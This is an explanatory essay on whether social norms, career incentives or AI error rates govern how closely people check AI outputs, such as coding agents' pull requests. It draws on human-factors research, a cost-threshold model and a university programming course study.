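# Do peer norms and career expectations, or measured error rates, set how much people rely on AI outputs they are meant to check?

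## What it means to rely on an output one is meant to check

Human oversight of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it, as when a doctor confirms a suggested diagnosis or a programmer approves AI-written code. People often check too little, and at other times they reject work that was right. Researchers who study pilots, operators and clinicians mostly explain this by the machine's reliability and by how much attention and effort checking takes. Other researchers point to what colleagues do and what the checker expects a career to reward. The two explanations are hard to weigh against each other, partly because "reliance" refers to several different behaviours.

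Some programmers review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. In many teams, a second person has to approve a change before it becomes part of the product. The author used to be a colleague but may now be a coding agent, an AI system that can inspect a project, edit the files and open the pull request with little human direction. Suppose an agent has rewritten the part of a shop's website that applies discount codes. The code reads well, the tests pass, and the programmer reviewing it has a dozen more changes to review before the end of the day.

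Reliance means acting on a machine's output in place of one's own judgement or further checking, as the programmer does by approving the change because the agent is usually right, without working through it. Reliance is not wrong in itself, and people don't usually redo a calculator's sums by hand. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output when the person could have caught the error, such as a fault that lets customers apply the same discount twice and that five minutes with the code would have revealed. Under-reliance is rejecting or redoing an output that is right. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, describes both dangers in code review, where reviewers may approve plausible code without enough scrutiny or reject useful work despite sufficient evidence for it.

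Definitions of over-reliance differ on whether the checker must have been able to catch the error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the knowledge to act differently. The narrower definition, which covers only errors the checker could have caught, suits this question better, since neither stricter colleagues nor closer attention would help a checker who had no way of finding the error. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to judge what a reasonable check would have found.

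Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. Surveys often ask about perceived over-reliance, which is a person's own sense of leaning on a tool too much. People who report it may or may not approve bad code. Trust is also an attitude, so a reviewer can trust an agent and still read every line, or distrust it and approve its code anyway to meet a release deadline.

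### Adopting, accepting, checking and catching

Adoption is the decision to use a tool at all, which the programmer's employer may have made in the example. Accepting is approving this particular change. Checking is whatever the programmer does to find out whether the change is right, such as reading it, running it or writing another test. Catching is finding the error when there is one. These do not always occur together. A reviewer can check carefully for an hour and still miss the double discount, or approve unread code and be right, since most of what the agent writes is fine. A study that counts how many people use a tool measures adoption, and its results do not carry over to the other three.

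Records from real projects don't reliably show whether a person checked an output. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, where programmers share and review code, and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. Other AI systems did much of the recorded reviewing, and by the study's counts a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests. People did not necessarily accept the other 84% unchecked, because a project's maintainer can read a change and merge it (add it to the product) without leaving a comment, and some of the unreviewed changes may never have been merged. A recorded human review may also involve little checking, since the study counts bare remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as well as detailed criticism.

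Laboratory studies can reveal more, though their usual measures have problems too. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people agree with the AI, and eight report how often people switch to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to rely on the AI. If the AI is correct in 95 cases out of 100, a person who agrees with everything gets 95 right without exercising any judgement. A person may also agree with the AI only because they would have given the same answer alone.

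To get round this, 20 of the 22 studies ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and allow a change. Researchers can then count how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, which they call relative AI reliance, and how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, which they call relative self-reliance. The design is good, but it has no natural counterpart in code review, where the programmer sees the agent's version before having one of their own.

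### Three error rates

Like "reliance", "how often the AI is wrong" can mean several things. The actual error rate is the share of the agent's changes that are wrong, which nobody knows exactly. The measured error rate is the share that somebody found wrong in a test or a record. The believed error rate is the programmer's own estimate. Suppose 8 in 100 of the agent's changes contain a fault, the company's tests and bug reports have revealed 3 in 100, and the programmer, who has had no bad surprises yet, would guess 1 in 100. Someone who says that reliance follows the error rate could mean any of these three rates.

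The measured error rate differs from the actual one partly because tests find only the faults they look for, and partly because the most convenient records, such as whether a pull request was merged, measure something else. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests and concludes that these outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent. A pull request may be rejected because of the project's workflow or for a reason no reviewer wrote down, and one may be merged because a person fixed it first.

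People's beliefs about AI outputs can differ from both how they check them and how often the outputs are wrong. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents rated their initial trust in AI-authored pull requests lower than in human-authored ones. This figure measures reviewers' attitudes, not the quality of agents' code. Respondents were also more likely to say they would block an AI-authored change if some doubt remained (43.9%) than a human-authored one (19.4%). These are self-reports, and the GitHub records give some reason to be cautious about them, though the two studies looked at different people.

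A measured error rate can affect how a programmer checks an agent's work only by influencing what the programmer believes the rate to be. This happens if somebody tells the programmer the measured rate, or if the programmer has seen enough errors to arrive at a similar figure. Even then, an average is a rough guide, because the programmer needs to know the chance that this particular change is wrong, and an agent with a 3% error rate overall may do far worse on discount rules.

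### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, an older term from research on aviation and medicine, is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers both commission errors, where a person follows a wrong output, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The programmer makes a commission error by letting the agent delete a function it describes as unused when another file plainly uses it, and an omission error by missing the double discount because an automatic scanner raised no warning.

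The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the effects of correct and incorrect prescribing alerts separately. The alert software was very different from current AI. Correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software. Apparently they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe.

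Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its chance of failure calls for. A complacent programmer has stopped looking, while one with automation bias may see contrary evidence and still go with the machine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift, which is close to the programmer's situation. The two concepts overlap enough that Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), offered a single model for both. Because complacency is defined relative to the system's chance of failure, a low rate of checking is not enough to show it. Someone who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails may be dividing their attention sensibly.

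The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites medical diagnosis among other settings, and an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Accountability is social, so the report's summary leaves room for a social explanation, although it mostly concerns mental shortcuts.

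### Why a person checks, and what mistakes cost

Automatic tests cost less than human reviewers and aren't affected by fatigue. But a test compares the code with a written expectation, and it will pass a change that meets that expectation but defeats the real purpose. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may share the same misunderstanding. Reviewers seem to recognize this. Among the respondents of Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-authored change, against 28.5% for a human-authored one, and they put less weight on test coverage. A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of respondents when an AI had written the change and for 14.6% when a human had.

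Companies can respond to failures by requiring human checks, but outsiders can't always tell what a company requires. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

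European law makes the human check a duty for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the EU's AI Act on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them disregard, override or reverse an output. The form must also let them stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. An ordinary coding agent falls under neither annex, so the programmer's duty to check comes from the employer.

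*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the law puts the duty of awareness on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. If workplace habits drive over-reliance, a warning from the system's provider will reach people who already know they should check its outputs.

Both over-reliance and under-reliance can do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases a language model had made up. The harm from under-reliance is less visible. A prescriber who dismisses correct alerts loses the protection they offer, and a programmer who rewrites every sound change an agent makes gets only extra work from it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. A reviewer can eliminate over-reliance by rejecting every output, including the correct ones, so a study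 that counts only accepted errors may score blanket rejection as good performance.

### What "set" could mean

Researchers distinguish two kinds of norms through which colleagues can influence the programmer. A descriptive norm is what people think others in their group do, and an injunctive norm is what they think those others approve of. The two can conflict within one team. The programmer may believe that everyone else approves the agent's changes after a glance, while those same colleagues may still believe that everyone ought to read the code. Career expectations are beliefs about what will bring a job, a promotion or a good reputation. If managers count merged changes, an hour of checking that finds no errors looks wasted.

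Whether such things, or measured error rates, "set" how much people rely depends on what the verb means. A small model helps. Let R be the share of outputs that a checker accepts without further checking, E the measured error rate and N the strength of the social pressure to rely. The simplest equation that lets each matter, and lets one alter the effect of the other, is

R = a + bE + cN + dEN

Here a is baseline reliance, b is how reliance responds to errors without social pressure (presumably negative, since people should rely less on a worse machine), c is the effect of social pressure when the machine makes no errors, and d is how much pressure changes the response to errors.

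On the strongest reading, social factors fully determine reliance, so b and d are both zero. The agent could get ten times worse, and the programmer would keep approving its output as long as the colleagues did. One sound experiment would refute this if it showed reliance changing with the error rate while the social setting stayed the same.

A more moderate claim is that both social factors and error rates matter, but the differences in social factors that occur in real workplaces change reliance more than the differences in error rates do. Testing this requires a study that measures both, and the result will depend on how much each one varies. A change in a whole team's habits would probably affect reliance more than a rise in errors from 1% to 2%, but probably not more than a rise from 1% to 40%.

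Norms may also change how people respond to error rates, in which case d is not zero. For example, suppose two teams use the same agent and its error rate doubles. One team starts reading the code, while the other carries on as before. An experiment that varies only the errors, or only the norms, cannot detect this interaction. The interaction is compatible with the moderate claim, since norms could both outweigh error rates and weaken people's response to them.

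The equation leaves out the checker's beliefs, which may account for much of the influence. Colleagues who approve quickly might persuade the programmer that the agent is good. The programmer then responds sensibly to a false belief, and it is hard to say whether the cause was social or a matter of reliability. To distinguish this from plain conformity, researchers would have to ask checkers what error rate they assumed, as well as watch what they do. Errors can also shape norms. A bad outage may change a team's habits within a week, so a survey correlation between norms and reliance may reflect errors that the team met earlier.

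## Two explanations of reliance and what each predicts

The social explanation comes from sociologists and information-systems researchers, who studied why groups of people adopt some technologies, remake them and drop others. The reliability explanation comes from engineers and psychologists, who studied why pilots and plant operators failed to step in when a machine went wrong. Both fields' theories are less one-sided than they look from outside, which makes it harder to say what evidence would count against either.

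### Social shaping of technology

Social shaping of technology is the theory that social groups, and not technical capability alone, determine how a technology is made and used. It stands opposed to technological determinism, the view that what a technology can do settles how people will behave with it. Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from Social Shaping Theory*, give an example from teaching: the belief that universities must overhaul their programming courses because large language models can write code. (They used the theory to frame a study of students on one such course at the University of Michigan.)

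They cite Ames and Reich's work on the One Laptop per Child programme and massive open online courses as evidence against determinism. The people behind both projects expected technology to transform education at scale, but both fell short, partly because the planners gave too little thought to social and individual factors. This is decent evidence that a technology's capability doesn't guarantee its success. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because a child who leaves a laptop in a drawer has failed to adopt it, which is different from accepting a wrong answer.

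Mackay and Gillespie, whose version of the theory Padiyath and colleagues follow, divide the shaping of technology into the spheres of design, marketing and appropriation, which are not sequential stages. In design, developers build both functions and meanings into a tool, and their ideology affects both. Marketing creates demand and feeds back into further development. In appropriation, users take up a tool, adapt it to their purposes, and keep or drop it, sometimes in ways that neither designers nor marketers intended. The bicycle, for example, began as transport, and first-wave feminists made it a symbol of empowerment.

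All three spheres could affect the programmer who reviews an agent's code. A designer decides whether the approval button sits beside the changed code or beside the agent's summary of it. A vendor can advertise the agent as a colleague or as a drafting tool. The team may start only glancing at changes of under fifty lines, without anyone stating a rule. If the theory is right, two teams with the same agent and the same error rate can develop quite different checking habits, and those habits can persist after the agent gets better or worse.

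The theory doesn't specify how much the habits should differ, and it doesn't rule out an effect of errors. *Social Construction of Technology*, an encyclopedia article on a closely related school of thought, explains that its members accept that technology affects society and object only to leaving out society's effect on technology. So most social theorists never claimed that social factors fully determine reliance. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any result until someone specifies how large the effects should be.

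The critical article *The Social Construction of Technology* argues that most work in this school centres on the agency of groups and has contributed little on social structure. This criticism is especially relevant to career expectations, because a team can informally reinterpret what an agent is but can't do the same with the firm's promotion criteria.

### The technology appropriation model

Padiyath and colleagues take their account of the appropriation sphere from a model that Carroll, Howard and others developed in the early 2000s by studying how young Australians used mobile phones. The model describes how a technology changes from the form its designers envisaged ("technology-as-designed") to the form people end up using ("technology-in-use").

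When people first encounter a technology, they decide whether to try it. Attractors are features that make them want to, and repellents put them off. Someone whom nothing attracts never starts, which the model calls non-appropriation. Someone who does start evaluates the technology more deeply by using it. Appropriation criteria are the reasons to keep it and disappropriation criteria are the reasons to give it up, which a user can do at any time, even after months. Once the technology is part of everyday life, reinforcers maintain its use by meeting needs deeper than convenience. In *Identity, Power And Fragmentation in Cyberspace*, Carroll, Howard and colleagues (2001) describe these needs for young people as identity, the experience of power, and activities and relationships that hold together.

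Carroll, Howard and colleagues (2003) tested the model in *From Adoption to Use*. In mid-2001 they gave thirty people aged 16 to 22 a free phone with an early form of Internet access, and followed them for a month with focus groups, diaries, observation and itemized bills. At first, participants liked the features and the large screen, thought of the phone as something people their age would own, and never talked about not using it. By the end of the month, the bills showed that Internet use had dropped for almost everyone. Many participants had stopped using parts of the phone, and a few had stopped using it altogether. Carroll and colleagues concluded that the influences on adoption do not predict long-term use.

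The phone could not send text messages to people on other networks. At the start, participants said they would call those friends instead, since calls were free. In practice, many carried two phones and paid to text from their own. Surveys of intentions can miss this kind of behavior. The participants had misjudged what they would do because a text and a call had different social meanings between friends.

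Yet much of the phone's failure was due to poor performance. Email was difficult to type, connections were slow, and few websites worked on the small screen. So performance plays a large part even in a model that people cite as a social account of technology use. The study was also small, and it lasted only a month, which was too short to observe any reinforcers. The researchers acknowledged that removing the cost had changed how people used the phone.

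The model is about what becomes of a tool, so extending it to over-reliance on the tool's outputs means treating the checking routine as part of the technology-in-use. A company might introduce an agent whose work a person reads carefully and find, a quarter later, that the person just approves it. The programmer tried the agent because colleagues had it (an attractor), kept it because it cleared the backlog (an appropriation criterion), and now relies on it partly because heavy use is seen as a sign of keeping up with the field (a reinforcer). This extension is natural and gives career expectations an obvious place, but the phone study can't support it because a phone's owner has no stream of answers to verify.

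### The human-factors account

Much of the thinking about automation in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She noticed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine, which is exhausting, and to take over at the rare moments when it can't do the job. But an operator who no longer does the work gets no practice at it, so automation calls for more training, not less. A programmer who reviews code all day and seldom writes any could likewise slowly lose the ability to spot the double discount.

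Besides misuse and disuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley described "abuse", which happens when designers automate a function and managers install it without due regard for the people who will have to work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Their explanation of disuse shows how much this tradition can explain without appealing to norms. They argued that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the problem was. Suppose 10 in 1,000 code changes contain a security hole, and a scanner flags 9 of them along with 5% of the 990 sound changes. The programmer sees about 59 warnings, of which only 9 are real. A programmer who learns to dismiss the warnings is responding to the scanner's actual record, and will miss real holes as a result.

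Trust comes between the machine's record and the person's behaviour. In their influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, so a person may trust a machine but not rely on it because they lack time or because engaging it takes effort.

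Lee and See want trust to match what the machine can do, and they distinguish several ways it can fail to. Calibration is the basic match between trust and capability, so a reviewer who trusts an agent more or less than its performance warrants is badly calibrated. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A reviewer who trusts an agent that errs 1% of the time about as much as one that errs 20% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions separately, such as trusting an agent with page layout but not with discount rules. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the machine's capability does, for instance after an update.

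People have relied on automation both too much and too little, with serious results. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

On this account, a track record is only one basis for trust. Lee and See call it performance and add two others: process, or how the machine works, and purpose, or what its designers meant it for. Research on trust between people suggests that trust is less fragile when it rests on understanding the other person's motives than when it rests on reliable behaviour alone. By analogy, a programmer who understands why the agent fails on discount rules may keep trusting it on other tasks after a bad week, while one who knew only that it "usually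 works" may stop using it. The measured error rate could therefore have a large effect on the second programmer and little on the first.

The human-factors account also includes attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes the complacency that comes with having several tasks at once to manual tasks competing with the automated one for the person's attention. This predicts that the same reviewer, with the same colleagues and the same opinion of the agent, will monitor it less closely on a busier day, which neither error rates nor norms would predict. In the human-factors account, then, the effect of the machine's failures on reliance depends on what the person believes about them and how much attention the person can give.

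### Reputation, organization and planned behaviour

Human-factors researchers have also considered social influences on operators. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) proposed that social and motivational processes, as well as cognitive ones, can make a team of a person and a computer less productive. Lee and See's model includes reputation and gossip among the influences on belief, and shows organizational structure and cultural differences elsewhere in the diagram. People often trust someone they have never met because of what others report or because of the person's role, as when they trust an engineer because of the education and regulation behind the title. They may also trust a machine because colleagues vouch for it.

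Lee and See added that "very little research" had investigated any of these factors for automation. They cite Riley's 1996 finding that pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and they treat it as a cultural difference between the groups. It might be, but pilots have also spent years with autopilots that work, so the finding could equally show individuals learning from experience.

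Interest in organizations has continued. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, list flatter organizational hierarchies and more capable automation among the trends that prompted their later review. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the older ideas about trust and reliance to AI agents in time-pressured work.

A more direct bridge between the explanations comes from Workman (2005), in *Expert decision support system use, disuse, and misuse*, which applied the theory of planned behaviour to software that advises on decisions. The theory is a later development of the Ajzen and Fishbein framework. Roughly, it holds that

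intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × perceived norm + w₃ × perceived control

where the attitude is towards doing the thing in question, the perceived norm is what people who matter to the person would want, and perceived control is how far the person feels able to do it. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are for the data to settle. Lee and See's summary of the framework runs from attitudes to intentions without a separate term for norms. Workman's choice of theory puts that term back, and it treats disuse and misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley had discussed largely in terms of alarms, workload and monitoring, as behaviour that other people's expectations might influence.

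A theory of intentions suits a programmer who decides to approve a change without checking it because everyone does, but it is less suited to one who meant to read the change and lost concentration halfway through. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, which is closer to the second case. The weights are also hard to interpret causally, because attitudes may themselves come from colleagues. A large weight on attitudes (w₁) would then hide a social influence.

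### A rule for when checking is worth it

A simple rule helps to show where each explanation would act. It is an illustration, not a finding about how people think. Suppose a reviewer checks an output when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the believed error rate and q is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one. L is the loss to the reviewer if an error passes, and c is the cost of checking (not the c of the earlier equation, which stood for social pressure). Counting both loss and cost in minutes of the reviewer's time keeps the arithmetic easy. Dividing by q × L gives the checking threshold, the believed error rate above which checking is worth its cost to the person checking:

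p* = c / (q × L)

Suppose q is 0.6, L is 100 minutes and c is 5 minutes. The threshold is then 5 / 60, or about 0.083. A reviewer who thinks 5% of the agent's changes are wrong expects a check to save 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes. The check takes 5 minutes, so the reviewer skips it. If the reviewer thinks 10% are wrong, the expected saving is 6 minutes, so the reviewer checks.

So far, the example fits the reliability explanation. But if the team shares the blame for errors that get through, each reviewer loses only 50 minutes per error, and the threshold doubles to 0.167. At a believed error rate of 10%, a check now saves only 3 minutes, so the reviewer stops checking, even though neither the agent's error rate nor the reviewer's estimate of it has changed.

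Norms can also change p, when colleagues' lack of concern persuades the reviewer that the agent is safe, or c, when the team complains about anyone who holds up the queue. Each of the following cases starts with a reviewer who checks changes and believes that 10% of them are wrong, and q stays at 0.6 throughout.

| What changes | p | L | c | Threshold | Does the reviewer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
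| Nothing | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 0.083 | Yes |
| The agent improves and the reviewer learns of it | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.083 | No |
| Colleagues' confidence makes the agent seem better than it is | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.083 | No |
| The team shares the blame for errors | 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 0.167 | No |
| Colleagues resent delay, which adds 2 minutes' worth of unpleasantness | 0.10 | 100 | 7 | 0.117 | No |
| Other urgent work makes each minute of reading dearer | 0.10 | 100 | 7 | 0.117 | No |

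In every row but the top one, a reviewer who used to check has stopped, so behaviour alone can't tell these cases apart. Asking reviewers about their beliefs would identify the two cases in which p fell, but distinguishing the improved agent from the falsely reassuring colleagues also requires the actual error rate. The last two rows have the same numbers, although one describes a norm and the other a heavy workload.

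The loss of practice that worried Bainbridge would lower q. If a reviewer who no longer writes code catches only 30% of errors, the threshold is again 0.167, so checking is no longer worthwhile when the reviewer believes the error rate is 10%. A team could also raise q by sharing which kinds of change tend to hide faults. Career expectations can increase checking as easily as reduce it. If the reviewer's name goes on every failure and L is 200, the threshold falls to about 0.042, and checking is worthwhile even at a believed error rate of 5%.

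L is the reviewer's loss, not the company's. If a faulty discount loses the company the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, the company would want a check whenever the error rate exceeded 0.8%. The reviewer, who would lose 100 minutes, checks only when the rate exceeds 8.3%. Between those two rates, the company sees over-reliance whenever a catchable error gets through, but the reviewer is responding sensibly to the incentives the company set. Better information about the error rate wouldn't close the gap between the two thresholds.

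### Where the rule fails

People don't do this calculation for each output. A reviewer who has approved two hundred changes without trouble has a habit that can persist well after p has crossed the threshold. The habit can also sustain itself, because checking is one of the main ways to find out how often the agent is wrong. Someone who stopped checking when they believed the error rate was 5% may not notice when the true rate reaches 10%, unless a customer complains or a colleague tells them. The rule takes p as given and doesn't explain how people learn it.

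The rule also predicts only whether someone decides to check, not whether the check succeeds. A reviewer can intend to read a change, scroll through all of it and take in very little. In the rule's terms, this person spends the full c while q has fallen close to zero, and they may not know it. Attention theories concern such lapses, which are a reason to separate evidence on whether people check from evidence on whether they catch errors.

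Rare errors cause a worse problem. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a fault whose harm to the reviewer equals 50,000 minutes of lost time (in effect, losing the job). With q at 0.6, a check saves 30 minutes on average, so under the rule, the reviewer should check everything. But a person who reads hundreds of sound changes for each faulty one finds it hard to stay alert, so q is unlikely to stay at 0.6. The rule treats p and q as independent, but in monitoring work q may fall because p is low. Improving the machine would then make its remaining errors harder to catch.

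Reliance is also a matter of degree, and Lee and See warn that their own treatment simplifies this. Reviewers skim, sample, or read only the file that worries them. The rule covers only half of the problem, since it can't explain why someone would discard a correct change and rewrite it by hand.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A clean test of the reliability explanation changes the agent's error rate while holding the social setting constant. For example, the rate might rise from 2% to 40%, with enough feedback for reviewers to notice. If they report the new rate correctly but check no more than before, that is strong evidence against the reliability explanation. The same result after a smaller increase would be weaker evidence, because the explanation itself predicts that a reviewer with a checking threshold of 8.3% will treat 1% and 5% alike. The classic monitoring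 experiments varied reliability in a similar way.

The reverse experiment tells people about their colleagues while keeping the error rate fixed and stating it. Suppose all the reviewers learn that tests found 10% of the agent's changes to be wrong, and half of them also hear that most of their colleagues approve changes unread. If that half checks less and also reports a lower believed error rate, the norm worked as information, as gossip does in Lee and See's model, and the result fits both explanations. If that half checks less but its believed error rate hasn't changed, the norm must have changed the stakes or the effort of checking, or people were conforming, and the reliability explanation doesn't readily account for that.

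Career expectations can affect checking only if someone is watching or might later read a record of it. To test their effect, one could have reviewers approve changes either privately or with a manager able to see how long each review took, keeping the penalty for a missed error the same. Any difference in checking would then have to come from what reviewers think the manager wants to see. Visibility might increase or reduce checking, since some managers prize thoroughness and others speed.

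Attention has a different signature. Norms give no reason for the same person on the same team to miss more errors late in a shift, or when a second task arrives. Logs can help here. A reviewer following a norm of quick approval will often not open the changed files, while one whose attention has lapsed will open them, spend a normal amount of time and miss the fault anyway. (The logs won't settle every case, because someone who wants to look diligent can open files too.)

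Another rough test is possible when someone changes teams but keeps using the same AI agent. If their rate of checking moves towards that of their new colleagues while the agent's error rate on their work stays the same, that favours the social explanation. This is weak evidence if the new team also has easier code or a longer queue, which is very often the case.

The best design would vary error rates and social setting together. Using the numbers from the worked example, the believed error rate would be 5% or 10%, and blame would fall on one reviewer or on the whole team. The rule predicts checking in only one of the four combinations, a 10% error rate with individual blame. A researcher would therefore find no effect of error rates if they studied only teams that share blame, and no effect of blame if they studied only the 5% agent.

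## The Michigan programming course study

Padiyath and colleagues followed one class at the University of Michigan through the autumn of 2023 and looked for links between students' beliefs about AI, their use of it and their exam results. They did not vary the error rate or the social setting. They concluded that students' use of large language models was associated with their career expectations and their beliefs about classmates' use. Almost all the data concerned adoption or attitudes, and the study did not measure whether students checked AI outputs.

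### One course, two surveys and ten interviews

The course, Data-Oriented Programming, teaches intermediate Python to students who have passed a first programming course. Information science majors usually make up about half the class, and computer science and business majors about a fifth each. The researchers say information science students tend to picture themselves as designers, data scientists or people who work alongside programmers, while computer science students expect to become software developers. This mix makes the class a good place to look for effects of career expectations.

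Students could use AI on homework if they listed it and said what it had helped with. The instructors accepted it for explaining and debugging code but discouraged students from generating complete answers. They warned in the syllabus that AI can produce incorrect code and that students remained responsible for it. The university gave everyone free access to several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Students took the two midterm exams under supervision, without AI or the internet.

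Of the 203 students, 158 completed a survey in the third week about their programming self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability to program. In the last week of classes, 158 students, not necessarily the same ones, completed a separate anonymous survey about AI. The researchers also had midterm scores and the AI use that students declared on eight homework assignments and two projects. They interviewed ten volunteers early in the next term.

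The survey about AI was anonymous, so the researchers analysed it separately from the named records. This meant they couldn't test whether students who thought everyone was using ChatGPT later declared more use of it or scored lower in the exams.

The declarations may also be incomplete. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) describes a study by Gonsalves at King's Business School, where 74% of students left a mandatory declaration of AI use blank. In interviews, they cited fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, uneven enforcement and the influence of peers. Michigan's policy was friendlier, but Padiyath and colleagues acknowledge that shame may have kept some students from disclosing their use. If peers influence who declares, declared use partly reflects norms about admitting to AI use.

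### Career expectations

In the final survey, students rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that over-relying on AI could hurt their ability to get a programming job. They also rated whether they would rather learn to generate code with AI than learn to program themselves. Among students with the same major and self-efficacy, each extra point of concern about job prospects went with about a sixth of a point less preference for AI (regression coefficient −0.168, p = .049). The predicted difference between the least and most concerned students is about two-thirds of a point.

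This effect is small and barely statistically significant. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to just below zero. Fear, major and self-efficacy together account for 9% of the variation in students' preferences (R² = .09), and fear adds only about 2 percentage points of that, judging by its t-value. The researchers corrected for multiple testing in a later set of ten regressions but not in this one, and this result would not have stayed significant after much correction.

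The outcome is also only a stated preference about learning. The interviews come closer to behaviour, and in them career expectations pushed students both ways. One computer science major thought people entering the field should know how to use AI appropriately, because the industry would use it. An information major who didn't expect to program much in her career just wanted to get through the class. Another computer science student handed ChatGPT the work on regular expressions, a notation for finding patterns in text, because he doubted he would ever need them. Declared use rose on that homework, which fits his account, though students may have found the topic hard.

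So these students' expectations seem to have affected which material they thought was worth learning. In terms of the checking threshold, the student who skipped regular expressions expected to lose little by not understanding the code. A professional reviewer also has managers to satisfy, and the Michigan study included no one in that role.

### What classmates seemed to be doing

Students rated their own use of AI in the course at 3.5 out of 5 on average and their classmates' use at 4.3. If they reported their own use honestly, they overestimated their classmates' use on average. Some of the gap may come from students understating their own use out of embarrassment. Padiyath and colleagues rightly say only that students "may have overestimated" their peers' use.

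Their significance test seems to answer a different question, however. They report a chi-squared statistic of 36.44 with 9 degrees of freedom for 148 students. Nine degrees of freedom would fit a table that crosses four levels of own use with four levels of perceived peer use, and a test on such a table shows whether the two ratings are related, not whether one is higher. (A gap of 0.8 points among 148 students would probably be significant on a suitable test too.)

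If the ratings are related, heavier users most likely thought their classmates used AI more. Peer influence could explain this, but students' own use could also shape what they believe about their classmates. Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, discuss social projection, in which people who can't see what others do assume that others resemble them. A student who uses ChatGPT every day would then infer that everyone does, so the student's use would produce the perceived norm.

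Later studies don't consistently find an overestimate of peers' AI use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a December 2024 survey at Middlebury College in which students guessed on average that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 61.6% reported doing so. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) concludes that students underestimated their peers. About 75% of its students in 2024 reported using AI on homework at least occasionally, and only half guessed that three-quarters or more of their peers did. Those figures would also fit a class whose median guess was about right. The Michigan overestimate may be peculiar to that class in 2023, or it may come from the rating scale. "Frequent" use can mean one thing for oneself and another for a classmate, while a percentage leaves less room for interpretation.

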